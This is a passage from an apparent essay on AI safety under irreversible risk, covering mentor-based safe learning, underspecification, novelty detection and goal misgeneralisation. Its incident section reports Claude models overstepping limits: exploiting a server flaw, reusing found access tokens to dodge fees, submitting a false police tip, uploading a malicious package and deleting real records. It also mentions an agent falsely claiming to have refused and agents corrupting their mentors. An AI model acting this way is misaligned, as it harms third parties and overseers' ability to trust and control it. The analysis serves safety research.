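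To learn anything from a mentor's answer, the agent needs some link between one situation and another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call theirs *local generalization*: if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. More exactly, using the mentor's answer from situation x′ in situation x changes the payoff by at most

L × distance between x and x′

where L is a constant. Their example is a spot on an X-ray. If a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot, a 3.1 mm spot in the same place with the same density is probably harmless too.

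This isn't enough in general. Suppose the situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent choose in any other. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them, and about half its guesses are wrong.

Narrower sections make each mistake less dangerous, because the risk can't change much over a short distance. An adversary therefore chooses a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With L = 1, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, the adversary would use about 31,600 sections. Each wrong guess then has an average risk of only about 1 in 126,000, but the agent makes around half a million wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2 per cent. With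 100 million rounds and 10,000 questions, that chance falls to about 4 in a million. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent whose share of questions goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would.

The mentor in this construction follows a rule that can switch arbitrarily from one section to the next. Real mentors may follow simpler rules. One standard measure of a set of rules is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations in which the rules can produce every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "open the valve if the pressure is below c" have a VC dimension of 1, since no such rule opens the valve at the higher of two pressures and leaves it shut at the lower. The positive result assumes that this number is finite and that situations don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. (An alternative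 version lets an adversary choose the situations freely, but needs a stricter limit on the rules.)

Under these assumptions, a simple algorithm works. It gives a weight to each possible rule, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weight of rules that disagree with the answers. In each round, it draws a rule according to these weights and finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor took the action that the rule recommends. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor.

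The weights keep mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how much risk each mistake adds. The estimates below assume that one number describes the situation, and they leave out constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds, the agent makes about 100 mistakes that each add about 1 in 10,000 to the risk, for a total of 1 per cent. Over a billion rounds, it makes about 1,000 mistakes that each add one in a million, for a total of 0.1 per cent. The share of rounds in which it asks for help falls from about 10 to 3 per cent.

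Local generalization and simple rules are both necessary. Without local generalization, catastrophe is unavoidable in the worst case, even when the mentor's rule comes from a set with finite VC dimension. The result also becomes much weaker when a situation takes more numbers to describe. With ten numbers instead of one, the agent asks the mentor in 72 per cent of a million rounds, by the same rough formula.

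### Earning reward in a world with traps

An agent can easily avoid catastrophe by doing nothing, if that is safe. The 2025 paper ended with the question of whether an agent could also earn a high reward when some actions are irreversible, while getting no resets and asking fewer and fewer questions over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a 2026 journal paper by Plaut and colleagues, proves that it can, under similar assumptions.

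The proof compares a run by the mentor with a separate run by the agent from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into the part that comes from being in worse states than the mentor would be in and the part that comes from choosing worse actions in those states.

The algorithm for avoiding catastrophe turns out to limit both. Because the agent never sees its payoffs, it behaves the same way whatever they are, and its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. One of these functions could be the probability of staying out of some particular set of states. The guarantee then implies that the agent enters that set hardly more often than the mentor does, and this holds for any set. The agent therefore ends up in good and bad states about as often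 as its mentor. Over T steps,

total regret ≤ (T + 1) × R

where R is the agent's regret, measured as a sum, in the problem of avoiding catastrophe. Since R goes to zero as T grows, the average regret per step does too.

The main advance over Kosoy's result is that the number of states can be infinite. With a finite number, an agent that runs long enough can ask about every state, but a real agent may never see exactly the same state twice. The new agent also doesn't need a list of possible worlds, though it must know the set of rules that the mentor's policy belongs to. However, it is only guaranteed to match its mentor, while Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor.

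Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. If n numbers describe a state, average regret over T steps shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n + 2)). With n = 10, halving the average regret takes about four million times as many steps. The agent must also see the whole state and measure perfectly how similar two states are, but trained networks are far from perfect at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

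### Why would the mentor know?

All of these results leave the question about the valve to the mentor instead of the agent. But an engineer who has never seen this valve open may know no more than the operator. Kosoy acknowledged this problem in an earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which assumes that the mentor in effect knows the true world. She called the assumption unrealistic but saw no way to do without it, because what people know about the world limits what anyone can guarantee.

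She responds by asking for less, and also considers a mentor who has only beliefs about the world. If the agent regards those beliefs as well calibrated, in the long run it does as well as they allow. This is a sensible target, because a designer can hardly expect a machine to start out knowing more than everyone who built it. But a mentor who assigns disaster a probability of 0.10 and maximises expected reward will open the valve, just as the operator would alone. A mentor reduces the danger only by knowing more than the agent or by being more careful.

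Cohen, Catt and Hutter offer a different defence, arguing that a mentor can be safe without recognising danger. Some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that a human would never carry them out and might not see the danger. A person asked to approve or block such a plan could let it through, but would do something ordinary if asked to act. If the mentor can recognise danger, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prefer blocking, as in the Atari experiments, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

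This defence works best when the mentor acts in familiar surroundings. An agent may be halfway through building a nuclear reactor when it hands over control, and a mentor who has never built one could then cause an accident by doing something ordinary. Kosoy has suggested that the agent and the mentor both keep a diary of their reasoning. A sensible mentor wouldn't start work on a reactor without a written explanation of how it works, so an agent that learned from this mentor wouldn't either. The idea depends on the agent writing honest explanations that the mentor can follow, and it had not been formally analysed when she proposed it.

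The mentor's knowledge must also have come from somewhere. The paper by Cohen, Catt and Hutter compares a mentor to a parent, who lets a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. Parents learned from their own parents, but humanity had no mentor. Kosoy speculates that humanity survived mainly because no person or small group could easily lead everyone into a trap, so each life was a trial from which others could learn. This can't explain how people have dealt with dangers such as nuclear war, where even one trial would be a catastrophe. They have had to reason from related evidence, as the operator would if it had nobody to ask.

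### Mentors who make mistakes

Even a mentor who knows about the danger may open the valve by mistake. Suppose this happens with a probability of 0.001 per step in the disaster world. If the operator delegates 50 steps, the chance of ruin in that world is 4.9 per cent, or 0.49 per cent overall when p is 0.10. That is about a twentieth of the risk of opening the valve without help. Over 1,000 delegated steps, however, the overall risk rises to 6.3 per cent.

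Delegation therefore has to stop before the slips add up. The risk from slips is at most the number of delegations times the probability of a slip. In Kosoy's theorem, the number of delegations grows slowly as the agent plans further ahead, so a mentor could afford to become only slightly more reliable. (This is a rough extension of her result, which assumes that the mentor never slips at all.)

The earlier post does allow slips, but requires more of the mentor. Its mentor may take any action, with worse actions exponentially less likely. A commenter on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* asked whether such a mentor would sometimes walk into a trap. Kosoy agreed that it could, but the theorem requires the probability of this to shrink very quickly as the planning horizon t grows, faster than e^(−t^(2/3)) in her example. At t = 1,000, this bound is about 4 × 10^(−44). No human is this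 reliable, so the post shows that the method can tolerate slips in principle, but not that it would work with a human mentor.

The guarantees of Plaut, Zhu and Russell are relative to the mentor, so the agent inherits the mentor's risk. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with a probability of 0.999999 per round still has a 63 per cent chance of causing one over a million rounds. Software may act far more often than the person it learned from, so a risk too small to notice in a human career can become large. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, perhaps nobody should build the system.

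Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulates learners that receive data from flawed experts. A mistaken expert, who usually picked a wrong choice at random, gave no benefit in the worst case, though the learner's regret still went to zero, much more slowly. An adversarial expert could leave the learner worse off than having no expert data, by convincing it that it was in a completely different world. An operator misled this way into believing it was in the safe world would open the valve and have no chance to correct its belief afterwards.

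An agent might also corrupt its mentor, for example by manipulating them or tampering with the channel that carries their instructions. Kosoy's post handles this by assuming that corruption can be avoided for a long time with little loss, and that the mentor avoids it as if the agent would do its worst afterwards. She calls this much too strong, since by then the agent may have learned enough to detect the corruption and carry on without the mentor.

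### Doing better than the mentor

An agent that may take only actions its mentor might take can still do better than the mentor. Kosoy gives an example with three actions: one is a trap, one gives a reward of 0, and one gives a reward of 1. The mentor practically never takes the trap but chooses between the other two almost at random, so it earns about 0.5 per step. The agent delegates to the mentor for a while, learns which action gives the reward of 1, and then takes it every time, earning nearly 1 per step.

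The advantage can be much greater when a task takes many steps. Suppose the best plan has 20 steps, and the mentor has a 10 per cent chance of taking the best action at each. The mentor would complete the plan about once in 10^20 attempts, but the agent can learn about each step separately and then carry out all 20 in order. In Kosoy's model this is safe, because a state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so an action that is safe in a state is safe however the agent got there. In a real plant, a combination of familiar steps can cause a disaster that none of them would cause alone, and the agent may be the first to try that combination.

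The agent also needs to know what counts as success. It can tell which of the mentor's actions worked when it sees rewards, but if it has to infer the goal from the mentor's behaviour, the mentor's limits make that harder. Kosoy imagines someone who turns down a $100 bet on a chess game against Garry Kasparov. An AI might be able to win that game, but it can't tell from the refusal whether the person was afraid of losing, disliked chess or didn't want the money.

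None of this helps with an action the mentor would never take. If the engineer never opens the valve, even when it is safe, Kosoy's operator never opens it either, and Plaut's operator copies the engineer. Mentee might open it, but only by relying on its own prior about what happens next.

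## Do trained networks extend their knowledge to untested actions correctly?

If the engineer never opens the valve, the operator can rely only on its own beliefs about it. Those who trust a simple prior, or evidence from drawings and other valves, accept this because they expect a good learner to infer what the valve does from what it knows about other things. In practice, the learner is usually a neural network. Networks tend to prefer simple functions, but several fairly simple functions may fit the same training data and give different predictions for what happens when the valve is opened.

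### Two epidemics with the same case counts

The difficulty can arise even in a model with two unknown numbers. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, start with a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β × I × S/N − I/D

where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, N is the population, β is the transmission rate, and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. The case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately.

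Suppose infections in a city of a million people grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, doubling about once a week. A disease with D = 1 and β = 1.1 fits, and so does one with D = 20 and β = 0.15. In this model, the share of people infected at the peak is

1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD.

The first disease has an R of 1.1 and peaks at about 4,300 infected people. The second has an R of 3 and peaks at about 300,000.

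D'Amour and colleagues generated their case counts from the model itself, so the model was correct and only its two numbers had to be found. They used gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. The forecast depended on the initial guess for D, even though that guess was unrelated to the disease.

Epidemiologists get around this by using outside evidence, such as studies of how the virus develops in patients, to help estimate D. They can also eventually correct a bad forecast using data from the epidemic, because growth slows as fewer people remain to be infected. The operator's log of routine work never provides the data needed to correct a bad forecast about the valve.

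A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well in testing but behave differently elsewhere. Developers usually test models on examples set aside from the same source as the training data, so the tests measure performance only on that kind of data.

When training is underspecified, the data fit more than one solution equally well, so two networks trained in the same way may fail differently. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a lack of positivity, the problem statisticians face when nobody in a group received a treatment. Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of a misleading clue in the training data. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Any network trained on those pictures would be expected to use the same clue, because doing so improves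 the test score.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

To find out how common this is, D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of the same network and changed little except the *random seed*, the number that determines random choices such as the network's starting weights. They then gave each copy an ordinary test and a *stress test*, which checks its behaviour on inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way.

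| Networks | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier | 75.9% correct (standard deviation 0.1 points) | Pixelated images: 19.7% correct (2.4 points) |
| 30 copies of BiT, a larger image classifier | 86.2% correct (0.1 points) | Images with altered contrast: 46.2% correct (1.9 points) |
| 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, judging whether sentences have similar meanings | Agreement with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with gender statistics: 0.3 to 0.7 |
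| 100 copies of BERT, working out whom a pronoun refers to | Accuracy: 0.960 to 0.965 | Correlation with gender statistics: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The BERT stress tests measured reliance on stereotypes. One test checked whether a copy of BERT rated "a doctor is walking" as closer in meaning to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and how closely such ratings followed the share of women in each profession. Some copies relied on gender stereotypes far more than others, although their scores on ordinary tests were nearly the same.

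The ordinary score was also a poor predictor of which copy would do well under stress. For the image classifiers, the correlation between the two was too weak to distinguish from zero. D'Amour and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship among 1,000 simple models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. The rank correlation between a model's performance on British people and its performance on people from other backgrounds was 0.135.

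The result closest to the operator's problem comes from D'Amour and colleagues, who trained ten networks to detect an eye disease in photographs from four types of camera. The two networks they compared in detail gave about equally reliable probabilities for those four types, but differed markedly in reliability for a fifth type that was missing from training. The operator's decision changes at a risk of 11 per cent, so a difference like this could determine whether it opens the valve.

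On pixelated images, the average accuracy of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 fell by 56 points, and the copies differed by only a few points. Most of the loss was therefore common to all of them. Comparing copies can show that training left some behavior undetermined, but agreement between copies doesn't show that they are right.

Scale and broader data helped. BiT, which had first trained on a much larger collection of images, classified 55.5 per cent of the pixelated images correctly, compared with 19.7 per cent for ResNet-50. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings, two copies of BiT gave different answers for about 25 per cent of the images, compared with about 51 per cent for two copies of ResNet-50. But the problem remained, and the copies of BiT varied more than those of ResNet-50 on images with altered contrast.

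Developers could train many copies of a network and keep the one that does best under stress. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tests whether copies that do well on one test set also do well on another. It measures how often a mathematical proof can guarantee that small changes to an image won't change a network's answer. For networks that read handwritten digits, results on the two test sets had a correlation of at least 96.6 per cent. For networks trained on another set of images, Mars Frost, the correlation was as low as 31.1 per cent. The valve poses a more basic problem, because developers can't stress-test a full opening without fully opening it.

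### Language models trained alike

Newer studies have repeated these comparisons with language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the five existing ones for a family of small language models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares the largest of these models, which have 410 million parameters, and finds that the predictions from two of the nine new seeds are much further from the rest than the others are from each other. Training error jumped suddenly in both runs, so developers could have spotted them without a stress test.

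*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracks how much models trained with different seeds disagree about the next word during training. After a brief initial phase, the models quickly become more alike, then diverge sharply. All but the smaller models then slowly converge again, and larger models do so faster. The models agree more reliably on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words that carry the content of a sentence.

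This is encouraging about size, since today's leading models are far larger than any of these, but less so about catastrophes, which are rare both in text and in life. If the same pattern holds for events as for words, seeds matter most for catastrophes, where the operator needs a firm answer. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites several further studies in which models that differ only in seed score almost equally well but generalise differently to unfamiliar inputs. It also cites studies in which small language models diverge even with every seed fixed.

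### A model that has read about the disaster

These experiments are a poor guide to a learner with much broader knowledge. A language model that manages a company's servers may never have wiped a production database, which holds the live records the business runs on. But it was trained on manuals, accident reports and accounts by people who have wiped one. It can learn from these that the records are gone unless someone kept a backup, that customers will notice within minutes, and that a careful engineer checks which database a command will reach before running it.

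Other people have already tried the action that this model has not, and reports of their trials supply the outcomes that its own history lacks. The model still has to assume that the command in front of it will do what similar commands did in those reports. That assumption is safe for ordinary software, because the same program usually runs the same way on another machine. Evidence from other people's trials seems to me the best reason to expect a trained network to judge many dangerous actions correctly. This reason is much weaker for an action that nobody has taken, such as opening a valve of a new design.

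Several recent tests measure whether models use this kind of foresight. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built 60 small worlds in which looking at something can be irreversible. An agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change an event, but whatever it has read stays true. In an invented example, an agent wants to go back and stop a parcel from being sent, but it can't if it has already read a record that the parcel arrived.

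DeepSeek Flash rarely read the trap record, which locks a change when read. Four other models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, read it in a quarter to three quarters of episodes. Three of these four played perfectly when reading didn't lock anything, so the task wasn't too hard for them. After reading the trap record, these three almost always gave up the locked change or tried it while saying that it would fail. They could work out the consequence of reading the record, but often did so only after reading it.

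The effect of reminders supports this explanation. Adding a one-sentence reminder to the rules prevented between a third and a half of these models' trap reads. Putting the same sentence on every record prevented most of them, and worked as well as notes stating exactly what each record would lock. Since the reminder didn't say which record was the trap, the models must have been able to work that out themselves. The fourth model, the much older GPT-4o-mini, didn't improve with any kind of help. These are artificial puzzles with a stated rule, so they show whether a model applies a rule about irreversibility, but not whether it would discover one.

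An agent could also imagine the result of each action before taking it. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) finds, in a simulated household, that much of the benefit comes from restating, at the moment of choice, what the agent already knows. Notes that recall the history take less computation and provide part of the same benefit. This fits Zhang's results, and it also means that imagination can't replace evidence. An agent that trusts an overly optimistic simulation may act when the conditions for success are missing.

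An agent can also recognize a danger too late to avoid it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents know when not to act, describes a failure in which an agent takes an irreversible action and then claims to have refused. Anyone who read only the final message would think the agent had recognized the danger in time.

### Beliefs in words and beliefs in choices

A model's stated prediction may differ from the expectation that its choices imply, so asking whether it expects harm involves two separate questions. A third question is whether either the prediction or the implied expectation is accurate.

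The valve shows why choices are hard to interpret. An operator that opens the valve seems to believe that the risk of disaster is below 1/9. But this assumes that it values a ruined plant at 0. Suppose it cares less than its designers intended, and treats a ruined plant as worth 0.75. Opening the valve is then worth

0.9(1 − p) + 0.75p,

which is more than 0.8 whenever p is below two thirds. An observer who sees the valve open can't tell whether the operator thought disaster unlikely or hardly minded it. Asking the operator might help, but only if its answer reflects the belief that guides its actions.

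### Unintended actions on real websites

The same questions apply to real incidents. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic described several cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching webpages.

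In the best-known case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description, and submitted the form without a name. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

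Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, this case is the clearest candidate for a missing belief, since the model may not have considered that a detective could read the tip. But a model may know about a consequence without considering it. Haiku 4.5 would very probably have answered correctly if asked who reads police tips, just as Zhang's agents could work out what a record would lock when something prompted them to.

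Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports another case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. We can't tell from the action alone whether the model forgot where to stop, thought submitting was harmless, or knew it wasn't and submitted anyway.

Ignorance is a much less likely explanation for the remaining cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used the script to get the script's own code, found a flaw in that code, and used the flaw to run commands on the server. This plan required the model to predict accurately how the server would respond.

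Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the map's server. In a separate statistics project, it used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. The models that used link shorteners also had to find a way around a limit. In all these cases, the models seem to have predicted the immediate effects of their actions well enough. They may have had no belief about whether they had permission, or they may have believed they didn't and gone ahead anyway.

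Anthropic reports that the incidents had minimal real-world impact, and police found that the website had marked the false tip as spam. None of the actions was a trap, so the cases are evidence about how models use their beliefs, but only weak evidence about whether those beliefs would be accurate about a catastrophe.

### When statements and actions come apart

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

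Throughout the exercise, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic had largely taken such statements at face value and concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It later said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, the researchers first showed each result from the incident, on its own, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described new evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. So the model had the knowledge to reach the right answer but didn't apply it during the incident.

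The researchers stopped the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of its answers. That figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown stronger. The model was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

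Finally, the researchers edited the record to change the evidence and let the model continue from there. When the model was about to commit to the upload, signs of a real system increased how often it said the target might be real, from about 11 to 88 per cent of runs. It still took action outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs. If its statements measured the belief behind its actions, such a large change in them should have come with some change in how often it acted.

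A single line stating explicitly that the target was live on the public internet changed the model's behaviour. It then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. This resembles the behaviour of an operator that proceeds at almost any risk short of certainty, but the model's answers were too inconsistent to estimate precisely how much risk it would accept. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent instead of stopping.

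Timing mattered here, as it did in Zhang's puzzles. The model stopped in 90 per cent of runs when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it had read. It stopped in 55 per cent after one further turn of its own activity, and in 40 per cent after three turns.

Two other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack because the company shared a name with the exercise's fictional target and so seemed to be part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped as soon as it discovered the mistake. When the researchers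 reran that moment, however, the model usually continued the attack.

These experiments are limited because the researchers relied on other language models to classify many of the answers, and because an edited record can't fully reproduce the original situation. The UK AI Security Institute faced a similar difficulty in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers weren't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

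Models seem to know a good deal about the consequences of actions that people have often described, but to use that knowledge unreliably. Their behaviour shows some sign of progress. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own tests, reports destructive behaviour rates of 18 to 25 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview in one difficult set of coding tests, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But a lower rate could come from better forecasts of consequences, more care about the same forecasts, or a habit of avoiding certain commands.

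### An experiment that could settle the point

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need actions whose outcomes they know but the models have never seen or read about. They could invent several hundred simulated plants, each with its own chemistry, and train perhaps 20 copies of a model that differ only in seed. Each copy would get long logs of routine work in which the valve is never opened. For a third of the plants, it would also read the laws that determine what the valve does. For another third, it would read about similar valves elsewhere, and for the rest, nothing relevant.

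The researchers would then collect three measurements for each plant:

1. They ask the copy for the probability that opening the valve would ruin the plant.
2. They offer it a choice between a prize if a test opening ruins a duplicate plant and the same prize with a known probability q. The value of q at which it switches is the probability implied by its bets. Since the prize is the same either way, the answer shouldn't depend on how much the copy minds a ruined plant.
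3. They put it in charge of the plant and vary the reward for opening the valve, to find out how much it takes to make the copy open it.

Finally, they open every valve in the simulator and count the ruined plants. If the copies' forecasts are accurate, about 10 per cent of the plants they gave a 10 per cent risk should be ruined.

If the copies disagree with one another, training has not settled the answer. If they agree but the count shows they are wrong, they share an error that comparing them would not have revealed. If their bets are accurate but they still open dangerous valves, they have the right belief and either ignore it or don't care about the result. Repeating the third measurement with a reminder just before the choice would help distinguish these last two explanations.

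The experiment would work best for moderate risks. With 200 plants, an estimate of a 10 per cent risk has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. But when opening the valve raises the reward only from 0.8 to 0.8001, the break-even risk is about one in 8,000. At that rate, 200,000 plants would produce about 25 disasters. A copy might also behave differently because it recognises that the plants are simulated.

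The plants with no relevant documents would remain a special case, because a copy could match their disaster rate only by luck. As in any simulator, that rate just reflects what the researchers put in. It would be more useful to measure whether the copies are less certain about these plants than about the others.

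## Can a learner tell what is new, and is holding back safe?

A network that can't predict what an untested action will do may still be safe if it detects that the action is new and holds back. Pessimistic agents and agents with mentors both depend on this, and they also need a fallback that isn't itself a disaster.

### New in what respect?

Opening the valve is new if the operator classifies actions by which valve they move. If it classifies them as turning handles, it has done the same thing thousands of times. If it includes the time, every action is new, even the next routine adjustment. All these descriptions are true, but an operator that holds back from new actions will open the valve without hesitating if it classifies actions as turning handles, and will be unable to do anything if it includes the time.

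The learner therefore has to know which differences matter. For the valve, these are probably differences in which liquids would mix and at what pressure, but an operator that knew this would already understand much of the danger. Formal designs also depend on this choice. Golden Handcuffs makes it through the programming language that defines stopping complexity, and Plaut and colleagues assume a suitable measure of similarity between situations.

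Flagging whatever is rare in the data doesn't avoid the choice, because rarity depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a gauge's readings are spread evenly between 1 and 100 bar. On the ordinary scale, readings near 2 are as common as readings near 50. On a logarithmic scale, the density near 2 is only a twenty-fifth of the density near 50, so a detector might flag a reading of 2 as unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a ratio does not have this problem:

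probability of the input from a new source / probability of the input from the familiar source.

But to calculate it, a learner needs some idea of what new things look like, which is again a kind of prior.

Neural networks learn their own features, and training doesn't push them to learn any that don't help with the training task. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which doesn't require distinguishing dogs from cats. They then showed it dogs. A standard detector measured how far each picture's features were from those of the training pictures. It had a 54 per cent chance of ranking a dog as more unusual than a familiar picture, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

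Other detectors measure how unsure a network is about its answer, which is different from whether the picture is new, since a familiar picture may be ambiguous and a new one may look clear. When the researchers set such detectors to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures, the detectors also accepted over 60 per cent of new ones, on average across 14 networks.

Li, Lu and colleagues examined several common remedies:

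- **Choosing better features.** This raised the ranking score by more than 10 points on average, but the features that worked best for one collection of new pictures made detection worse on others.
- **Larger networks.** These did better. But even with the largest, a classifier that had seen labelled examples of both familiar and new pictures fell more than 5 points short of a perfect score on a hard test.
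- **Measuring uncertainty about the network's parameters.** This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, and in one experiment more familiar data made detection worse. An operator with this kind of alarm could become less likely to notice the valve with every routine step.
- **Training on examples of "something else".** A network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of something else. It then recognised bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters and mice.

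Despite these results, a learner may be able to notice novelty. Any system that has learned about dogs can easily tell a dog from a truck, and training on many kinds of things generally helps. A language model that has read a lot of chemistry may well have the features that matter for the valve. But its developers can't infer this from its skill at routine work.

### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

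A more exact definition counts an untested action as new if the hypotheses that fit the data disagree about its result. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) bases a theory of learning on this idea. In each round, the learner sees an input and either predicts the output or answers "I don't know", in which case it sees the true output. A single prediction that is off by more than ε makes the whole run a failure. The learner must keep the probability of failure below δ and may decline to predict only a limited number of times.

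Their first example is an agent looking for the cheapest route through a network of roads. Three known numbers describe each road, and its toll is a weighted sum of them. The agent doesn't know the weights. After one trip, it has learned that a road described by (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one described by (1, 0, 0) costs 1. It has never used a road described by (0, 1, 1), but the toll must be 3 − 1 = 2. The data don't determine the toll for a road described by (0, 0, 1), because weights of (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0) both fit and imply tolls of 1 and 0.

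So both roads are untested, but the agent is ignorant about only one of them. An agent that guessed the weights (1, 1, 1) would estimate the cheapest route at 14 when it costs 12, so it would never switch from a route that costs 13.

When the list of hypotheses is finite and there is no noise, a learner can answer whenever all the remaining hypotheses agree and say "I don't know" otherwise. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner with N hypotheses declines at most N − 1 times. Li, Littman and Walsh imagine a bar where one customer always starts a fight unless a certain peacemaker is also there. With 20 regular customers, there are about a million possible groups but only 380 ways to assign the two roles. The owner can learn to predict every fight after declining at most 379 times.

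Catastrophes can have a much less convenient structure. Suppose a control panel has 20 switches, and exactly one of its 1,048,576 settings ruins the plant. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that a learner that must never be wrong may have to decline to answer 1,048,575 times. If it may make one mistake, it never has to decline, because it can call every setting safe until it meets the ruinous one, but an operator can't use this method when the first mistake destroys the plant.

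The theory also needs a mentor who can supply the answer. Like Kosoy's safety envelope, it assumes that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. Li, Littman and Walsh left open what to do when it isn't, and *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) relaxes the assumption.

Scaling up is also difficult. Without noise, a learner has to admit ignorance at most 10 times to learn a weighted sum of 10 features. With noise and an allowed error of 0.1, *Knows What It Knows* gives a bound of around 10 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Researchers have struggled to get good bounds for much richer sets of hypotheses, such as those a neural network can represent.

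### Asking for help after missing the coin

Trained networks don't come with a list of hypotheses to compare, so researchers have tried rougher signs of unfamiliarity. A good test is CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent must avoid monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still played skilfully but usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

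Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in the data distinguished them. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour, more than shape, made an object count as familiar.

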